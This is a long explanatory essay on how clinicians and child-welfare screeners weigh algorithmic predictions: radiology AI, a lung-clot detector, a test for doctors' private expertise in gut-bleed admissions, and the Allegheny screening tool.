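Someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the correct likelihood ratio. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which the researchers call "automation neglect". If *b* is larger than *d*, the person gives it too much, which they call "automation bias". In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

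Automation neglect cannot explain why the AI sometimes did harm. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up when she estimates a patient's risk at above 50%, and her estimate for one patient is 40%. If a quarter of the correct adjustment for the AI's prediction raises her estimate above 50%, the full adjustment would too. As long as she gives her own evidence its proper weight, she changes only decisions that Bayes' rule would also change. She misses some of those changes, so she gains less from the AI than she could.

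The harm seems to come from treating the AI's opinion as independent. In the invented example, a radiologist who makes this mistake starts from a likelihood ratio of 3.9 instead of the correct 2/3. With the estimated weights, and leaving out a constant term, her estimate ends up at about 50%. Although she gives the AI very little weight, her estimate rises by ten percentage points when it should fall by nine.

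The radiologists' answers had the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probability estimates, on average, after seeing it, though correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how the mistaken adjustment compared with the correct one, before any reduction for automation neglect.

| Adjustment from treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI |
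|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Right direction, but too large | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the average result. The sorting depends on a statistical estimate of the correct adjustment, and the researchers did not preregister the tests of the different models. But a model in which radiologists treat the AI as independent fitted the data far better than the two alternatives that allowed for the overlap.

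Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works. If they misunderstood the AI, experience or better training might fix the problem. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make things worse in the cases where they move in the wrong direction.

### Working next to the AI

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, allowing for the cost of mistakes and about $10 per patient for a radiologist's time. If radiologists used Bayes' rule correctly, the AI would decide the clear cases alone and radiologists would see its predictions for the rest. Given how radiologists actually use the predictions, they should work "next to as opposed to with AI", in the words of the November 2025 version, with most cases going either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

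The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on the harm of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacities, the AI should decide nearly all cases if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI would mainly decide films where its predictions were confident, and radiologists would read those where its predictions were uncertain. The arrangement that minimised mistakes also saved about $5 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having them read every film unaided.

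This result is a calculation, and nobody tested the arrangement on live patients. It considers one condition at a time, while a real film may show several. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already removed the easy cases may also read the remaining ones differently. The result applies to this AI and to people who had just started using it. A better tool, or a radiologist with years of practice with AI, could change which cases are worth reading together.

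### Lung clots in daily practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists who used an AI in their ordinary work for up to five years. The AI looks for pulmonary embolisms, blood clots that block arteries in the lungs. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated properly. Doctors who suspect a clot order a CT scan with a dye that makes the blood vessels look white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps.

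Eight hospital sites installed the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise it showed a grey marker. For the typical radiologist, more than 99% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the AI worked mostly as a second opinion.

The study covers 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, with reports signed by 389 radiologists. Only 53,880 of the scans have an AI result. On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept a negative result more readily than a positive one.

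The rarity of clots could produce this gap by itself. If an AI with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% read 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a clot, it would flag 95 of the scans with clots and 18 of the healthy ones. A radiologist who never made a mistake would accept 95 of the 113 flags, or 84%, and 882 of the 887 negative results, or 99%. She would accept negative results more often without having any preference for them, because the many healthy scans produce enough false alarms to make a larger share of the positive results wrong.

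In the hospital data, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. The AI alone found a clot in 1.7% of scans and the radiologist alone in 1.6%. Both found one in 8.9%, and neither did in 87.8%.

### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year after the rollout and about 12% by the second. The rate then roughly levelled off. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right. Alternatively, radiologists may have become less critical and begun to accept false flags, which would be automation bias.

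Whether the radiologists' later behaviour was an improvement depends on how many of the flags were false, which the study did not check independently. If 12 in every 100 flags were false throughout, the radiologists must have dismissed at least 18 real clots per 100 flags in the first year, and their later behaviour was probably an improvement. If 30 in every 100 were false throughout, the later radiologists must have diagnosed at least 18 clots per 100 flags in patients who had none. Those patients might then have needlessly taken blood thinners, which can cause bleeding.

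A panel of experts could settle the question by re-reading a random sample of the flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report. If radiologists had learned, a growing share of their rejections would be right, and they would not accept more false flags than before. If they had developed automation bias, they would accept more false flags. Hospitals could also randomly hide the AI's result on some scans, with a safeguard for missed clots, to see how radiologists judge similar scans without it.

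The existing data are only suggestive. Radiologists continued to diagnose a clot in 2–3% of scans where the AI found nothing, so they did not start agreeing with it every time. However, that is an average, and the typical radiologist's rate fell. Accepting another 18% of the flags should add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The overall diagnosis rate did not obviously rise, but it is hard to interpret because it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month and emergency patients made up a much larger share of scans after the rollout.

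The AI's maker also improved how the alerts fitted into the radiologists' software, which may have made the AI's findings easier to see. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage staff to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

The first-year figures suggest a connection with the experiment. Agarwal's radiologists were new to CheXpert and gave it too little weight, and radiologists who were new to the clot detector also rejected many of its flags. If rejections later fell because the radiologists were learning, automation neglect may be partly a beginner's mistake. But we don't know which flags were right, so we can't tell whether the hospital radiologists were giving the AI too little weight to begin with.

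### Radiologists who looked often and radiologists who hardly looked

Individual radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive results. In the fifth year, the typical one rejected almost none, while those who disagreed most rejected about half. Some of this spread is probably noise. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans had read a median of seven with AI results. The AI flagged clots in about one scan in ten, so many of these radiologists would have seen one flag or none, and anyone who rejected their only flag would have a rejection rate of 100%.

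The hospital's software recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image before signing the report. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did so.

| Share of alerts the radiologists inspected | Agreement with the AI's positive results |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely inspect the AI's alerts disagree with it for different reasons than those who inspect them often. Those who rarely inspect the alerts may rely on their own reading rather than the AI's. Those who inspect them often may find more reasons to reject them, for example when a blur in the image looks like a clot.

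In the second group, frequent disagreement could also lead to frequent inspection, rather than the other way around. A radiologist who sees no clot has a good reason to look at what the AI marked, while one who has already found the clot does not. The recordings could help distinguish these explanations if they showed whether radiologists changed their minds after looking. Hovering is also a crude measure of attention, because a radiologist can look at the heat map without moving the cursor onto it.

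The study also found that women rejected 12% of the positive results on average, compared with 18% for men. Experience and the number of scans read made no significant difference. Because the study made several such comparisons, one modest difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the repeat scans can show

The researchers found that, of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, only 1,375 (3.8%) had a second scan within 30 days. This limits how much the second scans can show about whether the radiologist or the AI had been right.

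When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found none on 54% of the repeat scans. The radiologist could still have been right the first time, because the patients had probably received blood thinners and the clot could have dissolved. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of the repeat scans.

When the radiologist had dismissed the AI's flag, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on 31% of the repeat scans, and neither did on 65%. These patients had probably not been treated for a clot, so the radiologist may have missed some of these clots on the first scan, while others may have formed later. Judging by the percentages, the groups were very small, with about 26 patients who had a dismissed flag and about 48 who had a clot that only the radiologist had seen.

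The missing 96% are a larger problem. Doctors order another scan mainly for patients who are still ill or whose first result was unclear, so the labels are selective. The figures leave out patients with a dismissed flag who recovered at home, went to a different hospital, or died before a second scan.

The repeat scans are better evidence of what doctors do after a disagreement. About 9% of patients returned for another scan when only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, compared with 3.5% when neither the radiologist nor the AI had found one. Doctors may order more scans when a diagnosis is unsettled, or the disputed cases may be more complicated.

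Death rates don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right either. The 30-day death rate was 4.3% before the rollout and 5.1% after it, which the researchers describe as roughly unchanged. The difference is larger than chance would easily explain, but the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and more emergency patients. Most of the deaths would also have been among patients on whom the radiologist and the AI agreed.

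### The legal risk of disagreeing

A radiologist who dismisses an AI's flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how much this might matter in a study in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

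The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One heard nothing about AI. The others heard either that an AI had found the abnormality or that it had missed it too, and some of them also learned the AI's error rates. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found it, 72.9% did, Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In the chest case, a lung cancer on a CT scan, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, which was also more than when the AI had missed it.

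The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case, so the AI's result alone changed the jurors' view. That change is partly reasonable, because an AI finding a bleed is evidence that a careful person could have found it. But a lawsuit begins with a patient who was harmed, so the jurors heard about one correct flag and not about the false flags that the same radiologist may have correctly dismissed. In the London breast-screening study, arbitrators dismissed far more false flags than cancers.

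Error rates give jurors some of the background they lack. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bettelheim reports that, in general, information about errors reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume an AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise. Jurors need the same error rates as the radiologist to judge how much a flag should have influenced the radiologist, because a flag from an AI that raises many false alarms has a low likelihood ratio.

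How the radiologist used the AI also affects jurors' judgments. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes a second experiment by the same research team, with 282 participants and another missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after the alert, 53% did, although the final mistake was the same. The study did not examine why jurors judged the second radiologist more leniently, though a second reading suggests greater care. A second reading also takes time that a busy department may not have.

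Jurors may be more tolerant of disagreement with an AI when its advice is unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with an invented case about treatment. An AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The woman was harmed in every version. The participants (1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians) rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

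When the AI had recommended standard care, Americans rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. When it had recommended non-standard care, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, close enough that the researchers treated them as equivalent. Both German groups showed the same overall pattern, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag may be in a weaker position than a doctor who rejects an unusual dose, because there is often no accepted standard of care for a single ambiguous shadow.

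All of these are judgements of short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. Bettelheim notes that real courts have set few precedents. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

The fear of a lawsuit could change decisions before any court rules. In the invented X-ray example, where the correct probability was 31%, a radiologist who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad has a threshold of 50% and would not order follow-up. If the risk of being sued makes a miss three times as bad for her, her threshold falls to 25% and she orders it, although her opinion of the film has not changed. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans that raise costs and frighten patients.

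Legal pressure might also help explain the lung-clot results. A radiologist who feared being sued for dismissing a flag would accept more of the AI's positive results, but would have no similar reason to stop diagnosing clots the AI missed. The hospital's radiologists behaved this way on average.

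## Emergency admissions and whether doctors know what the model does not

An emergency doctor can ask a patient which medicines she takes and see how ill she looks, while a risk score uses only a few recorded facts. A doctor who overrides the score may be acting on information the score lacks, or the decision may just be noise. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test to tell the two apart and applied it to patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding (sudden bleeding in the gut).

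### How the test works

Let *X* be a patient's recorded features, *Y* the outcome, and *Ŷ* the doctor's decision, treated as a prediction of *Y*. The null hypothesis is that *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*. This means that among patients with the same recorded features, those the doctor admits are no more likely to need hospital care than those the doctor sends home. If the hypothesis is false, the doctor's decisions contain information about *Y* that no algorithm could extract from *X*.

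The test has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions.
3. Count the mistakes in the shuffled data, then repeat the coin tosses many times (1,000 in this study).
4. Find the share of shuffled data sets with fewer mistakes than the real one, settling ties by another coin toss.

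This share, plus a tiny correction for the limited number of shuffles, is the p-value. It is roughly the probability that a doctor with no private information would do this well by chance. If the null hypothesis is true and two patients have identical features, their two decisions were equally likely to have been the other way around, so the real data should look like any other shuffle.

Suppose a hospital has six pairs of patients with identical records:

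| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Admitted, bled badly | Sent home, recovered | Two more mistakes |
| 4 | Admitted, recovered untreated | Sent home, bled badly | Two fewer mistakes |
| 5 | Admitted, bled badly | Admitted, recovered untreated | None |
| 6 | Admitted, recovered untreated | Sent home, recovered | None |

Only the first four pairs are informative, because a swap changes the number of mistakes only when both the decisions and the outcomes differ within a pair. The coin tosses can produce 16 equally likely arrangements of these pairs. One has fewer mistakes than the real decisions, and four have the same number. Counting each tie as half gives a p-value of 3/16, or about 19%, which is weak evidence that the doctor knew anything extra. If the doctor had also been right about the fourth pair, no arrangement would have had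 fewer mistakes and only one would have tied, giving a p-value of about 3%.

An expert can pass this test and still be less accurate than a model. Alur and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on a recorded feature, a hidden feature and chance. The algorithm made the best possible use of the recorded feature but had no access to the hidden one, while the expert had both but considered only whether each was positive or negative. The expert's average squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33), yet the test detected the expert's use of the hidden feature in 94% of simulations.

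### What the doctors added

The study covered 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in an American academic health system between 2014 and 2018. The screening tool was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23. It combines two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, fainting, black stools, heart failure, liver disease and sex. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

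Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or came back with more bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
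| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The researchers call the score "arguably" more accurate than the doctors, and the qualification matters because the most accurate threshold, 7, would send home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome. Per 100 arrivals, the guideline threshold of 1 would miss about 0.4 more of these patients than the doctors did and lead to about five fewer unnecessary admissions. By these rounded figures, the score is the better rule only if a miss is less than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

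The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score. In 44 of these pairs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them (p < 0.001). Among the first 100 pairs, six differed in both ways, and the doctors were right in five (p = 0.061).

The doctors therefore seem to have known something that the nine inputs leave out. It may have been whether a patient took blood thinners, but the test cannot identify the facts they used.

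A small amount of extra knowledge can also produce a tiny p-value. Swapping the decisions made no difference in the other 956 pairs, probably in most cases because the doctors had admitted both patients. If a coin toss had determined which patient in each pair got which decision, there would have been about 40 more mistakes among these 2,000 patients. By this measure, the doctors' private information improved their accuracy by about two percentage points.

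### Where the test can go wrong

Poor matches can produce false positives. If one patient in a pair has a slightly worse blood test, the doctor is more likely to admit her, and she is also more likely to bleed badly. Swapping the decisions breaks that link, so the doctor seems to have private information even if the doctor looked only at the record. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with an expert who had no private information. The test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time, but it gave one every time when they forced all 500 cases into pairs.

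The 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients matched exactly only because the score rounds blood tests and other measurements to coarse scales, and the doctors could have been using the exact values. When the researchers matched patients on the exact values, no pairs were identical, but the closest 1,000 were very similar, and the doctors were right in 36 of the 42 informative pairs. Rounding is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The doctors' extra information could still be in the hospital's records, such as in a list of medicines, and a model with more inputs could then use it too.

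Close matches become harder to find as the number of features grows, so the test is poorly suited to models that use a whole scan or medical history. One solution is to match patients on the model's score alone, which tests whether the doctor adds anything to that particular model. This gave similar results for the bleeding patients.

The test also requires a loss function, a rule for how much each mistake counts. For yes-or-no decisions, the choice of loss function doesn't affect the result, because every informative swap adds or removes both one miss and one false alarm. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether doctors balance the two errors correctly. For numerical predictions, a badly chosen loss function can keep the test from detecting real expertise.

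A more serious problem is that admission can change the recorded outcome. A bleed that would have stopped at home may lead to a procedure if the patient is in hospital, and the admission then counts as correct. A patient who is sent home and later goes to a hospital outside the system counts as a correct discharge. Both effects make the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much smaller here than in most such data, because a separate specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure and because they could see readmissions within the region's dominant hospital system.

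The difficulty is greater when the decision is supposed to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who used algorithmic alerts and their own meetings with students to decide how to help them. Five kinds of help were still linked to students' later results after the analysis accounted for the recorded features. The advisers' notes also mention money troubles and personal circumstances that were not in the algorithm's data. But the same link could arise if the help worked equally well for anyone who got it. The paper shows that observational data alone cannot establish that advisers chose the right students.

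### Which cases to leave to the doctor

A hospital can use its doctors' private information more efficiently if it knows which patients they judge well. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for such patients in the same bleeding data. The 2,893 training patients had 669 different combinations of features, too many to study one by one, so they sorted patients into seven risk groups within which simple decision trees could barely separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes within the groups.

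However, the overall gain was small. On the 724 remaining patients, adding the doctors' decisions reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

The hospital could also choose, for each group, whether to admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctors decide. One policy left one group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no bad outcome, compared with 77.0% when the doctors decided alone. But its sensitivity was 97.4%, lower than the doctors' 99.7% and the 99% that guidelines expect. These figures may overstate how well the policy works, because the researchers compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients.

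A human opinion on a chest X-ray can be informative without being right most of the time. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight AI models on 500 X-rays. Neither side was clearly better overall at detecting atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue. All eight models reported atelectasis on 148 of the X-rays. Within this group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the X-rays that did not show it and recognised 84.0% of those that did.

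These percentages imply that a majority of five other radiologists saw atelectasis on 106 of the 148 films, and that the first radiologist disagreed with the models on 35 films and was right about 18. The disagreement was useful evidence because it raised the chance that a film was clear from 28% to 51%. But a hospital that always sided with this radiologist would have made only one fewer mistake on the 148 films than one that always sided with the models. The other two radiologists were right in 20 of 49 disputes and 8 of 15 disputes.

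Shah and colleagues found in their X-ray study that informative readings can leave the decision unchanged, and they criticise expertise tests for ignoring this. They also compared ways of choosing 10 of every 100 X-rays for a radiologist to review, counting misses and false alarms as equally bad. Choosing the X-rays where the radiologist was most likely to improve the decision added about nine correct decisions. Choosing those where the radiologist was likely to add the most information added about five, and choosing at random added about four. When false alarms were counted as five times as bad as misses, none of these methods gained much.

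### Should the doctor yield to the more accurate judge?

If a model is more accurate than a doctor on average, it may seem that the doctor should yield whenever they disagree. The argument has three premises:

1. The model is more accurate than the doctor on average.
2. Whoever is more accurate on average is more likely to be right in each disagreement.
3. The doctor should follow the verdict that is more likely to be right.

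The second premise is true of a disagreement picked at random, since the identity *d*(2*w* − 1) implies that the more accurate side is right in more than half of all disagreements. But a doctor may know something about her particular patient that changes the odds. The expertise test undermines the step from the average to the individual case, because the doctors' decisions still helped predict who would do badly among patients whom the score did not distinguish.

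Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 60 of them. In 25 of the 100 cases, the doctor is relying on a fact missing from the record, and she is right in 17 of those. The model is therefore right in the other 8, and in 52 of the remaining 75 cases. If the doctor always defers to the model, she makes 60 correct decisions. If she defers only when she has no extra fact, she makes 52 + 17 = 69.

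A defender of the argument could reply that doctors may see too many exceptions. If this doctor also refused to yield in 50 of the other 75 disputes, where she is right only 31% of the time, her total would fall to about 50. Always yielding would then be better than trusting her to pick the exceptions. This was Meehl's concern about broken legs, and it also applies to judges who override risk scores. The test cannot settle this concern, because doctors can have useful information without knowing when to rely on it. A hospital could find out by asking doctors to record their reason for each override and checking how often each kind of reason proves correct.

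The third premise also fails when one mistake is much worse than the other, since it may be better to admit a patient who will probably be fine.

### A superior, a peer or a reason for a second opinion

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch come close to accepting the argument for yielding. They wrote in 2021 that doctors have an epistemic obligation to align their verdicts with those of a superior AI, a view discussed in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). They worry that this would damage patient-centred medicine, and they allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse an override. The emergency data suggest that this know-how should play a larger role, as evidence about the patient that the doctor weighs from the start. Bjerring and Busch's position is more convincing for an AI that has all the doctor's information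 and uses it better.

Another approach is to treat the AI as a peer, meaning that its evidence and judgement are as good as the doctor's. Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. She cannot ask for the algorithm's reasons, so she struggles to decide how far to change her mind. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring seems reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. This is a good reason if she and those experts judged the same kind of photograph. It is weaker if she has also felt the lesion or heard how fast it grew, because she and the algorithm then have different evidence and are not peers in the usual sense.

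Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second doctor's opinion when an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. As Pozzi and colleagues explain their reasoning, two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and an AI cannot. The rule is a form of arbitration, and it works well when the first doctor knows something the AI does not, if she can tell the second doctor what she noticed.

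Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time that an emergency may not allow, and that the second doctor may add a third view. The rule also provides no check when the doctor and the AI agree and are both wrong. The extra work could be considerable, since with a threshold of 1, the emergency doctors' choices would have differed from the score's for between 6% and 34% of the bleeding patients, depending on how far the two overlapped.

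Many laws and guidelines instead give the human the final say. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules don't specify when an override is justified. They mention an accident at the English theme park Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured on the Smiler rollercoaster after a human overrode a computerised safety system.

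### When the dispute is about values

Pozzi and colleagues argue that some disagreements do not need to be resolved. In their invented example, a 75-year-old with a history of gut bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. They agree that there is a clot, but medical evidence does not settle whether clots this small need treatment. The AI's recommendation is meant to prevent harm from the clot, and the doctor's is meant to avoid another bleed. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about taking them.

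This dispute is about which risk matters more to this patient, so finding clots more accurately would not settle it. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement might prompt the doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners. They oppose using one standard procedure for all disagreements because the causes vary too much.

The doctor and the AI can continue to disagree, but the patient will either get the drug or not. A compromise dose is not necessarily safer than either original plan and could expose the patient to some of both risks. The case for leaving a disagreement unresolved is therefore stronger for beliefs than for treatment, and the patient's preferences may guide treatment better than a midpoint between the two recommendations.

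Other disputes are mainly about facts. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and wants to send the patient home with a follow-up appointment, while the AI gives a high probability of a heart problem and recommends admission. Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether the patient should hear about the disagreement and have a say in the decision. In this case, a quick heart test might be more useful than debating who has more authority.

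An emergency department could apply the same distinction when a doctor wants to admit a bleeding patient who scores 1. If the doctor's reason is that the patient takes blood thinners, the department can record this and test whether adding it improves the score. If the doctor considers a missed bleed much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, the department should discuss its threshold, since the same concern applies to other patients with that score. If the patient lives alone and could not call for help, the doctor may be right to admit her even if the score is right about the bleeding.

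## Child-protection hotline screening

On almost every call, screeners at child-protection hotlines have to consider things that a risk score does not measure. American agencies receive four million calls a year, involving about a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Agencies cannot visit every family, and screeners often have only minutes to decide which ones to investigate. Missing a case may leave a child with an abuser, while an unnecessary investigation may frighten a family that has done nothing wrong.

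The best-known model for these decisions is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016.

### What the Allegheny tool predicts

State law requires the county to investigate every report of what the law defines as child abuse. Screeners have discretion over the rest, which mostly allege neglect. These made up 85% of referrals, the county's term for reports about a family, in the data used in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

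The tool shows a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The first version combined two models, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Screeners saw the highest score from either model for any child in the family. Since late 2018, the tool has predicted only foster care placement.

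The models use county records about everyone named in the referral, including earlier reports, jail time, juvenile probation, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. They do not use race. They also do not use the caller's account, so an alarming call about a family with no history in these records can get a low score.

Each step on the scale covers 5% of the cases in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5%. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the tool, reports that fewer than half of the children with that score enter foster care, though the score is easy to mistake for near-certainty that they will.

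In the first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the family. Later versions keep this rule for families with a child under 16 and show a "high risk" label instead of the score. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children with the mandatory label.

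### What the screeners decide

The tool predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years, while the screeners decide whether someone should visit the family now. Because of this target mismatch, the two can disagree about a family without either being wrong.

Cheng and colleagues saw this happen in July 2021, when they observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. In one case, a judge had referred a boy who was already in custody. His family had several earlier referrals and had used public mental-health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave the referral a score of 20. The caseworker did not want to investigate because visiting the home would not help a child who was not living there. In another case, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the caseworker wanted one because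 the allegation was serious and an earlier report had alleged the same thing. The tool's predictions about foster care could have been right in both cases.

Screeners distinguish between risk, which concerns the future, and safety, which concerns the present. They ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds and whether a parent is using drugs. A child with nothing to eat needs help well before the end of the two years that a prediction covers.

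Some of the screeners also doubted that the outcomes the tool predicts measure abuse or neglect. Separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite, which produces repeat reports about children who are safe. A teenager may enter foster care after a conflict with a parent, even if there was no abuse. One caseworker pointed out that an investigation makes foster care more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

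Cheng and colleagues calculated that the screening tool alone would have made the right decision for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for screeners who had the tool. They counted an investigation as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. By this measure, an investigation counts as a mistake if the investigator finds an empty fridge and arranges help, and the child then stays safely at home, even though the screener may have hoped for exactly that outcome.

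### When the displayed scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, screeners saw some wrong scores because a software fault had replaced some of the family records the models needed with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Most were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 on which screeners had a choice.

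| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All with a displayed "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Those with the label only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners were especially good at catching scores that were too low. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. They were less good at catching scores that were too high. In the top band, they clearly investigated a smaller share of families with inflated scores than of families with correct ones, but there was no clear difference in the other bands.

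The investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had chosen well. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

Unlike the faulty tool, the screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct records in the county's data system. A working tool would also have had the records, but not the caller's account. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a data fault if they can check the data themselves, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a working model has made a bad prediction.

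The screeners did not ignore the score, and they seem to have used it as one piece of evidence among several. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall share stayed at about 45%. Without this rise, screeners ignoring the score could have explained much of the pattern, because families with high correct scores tend to have more worrying records.

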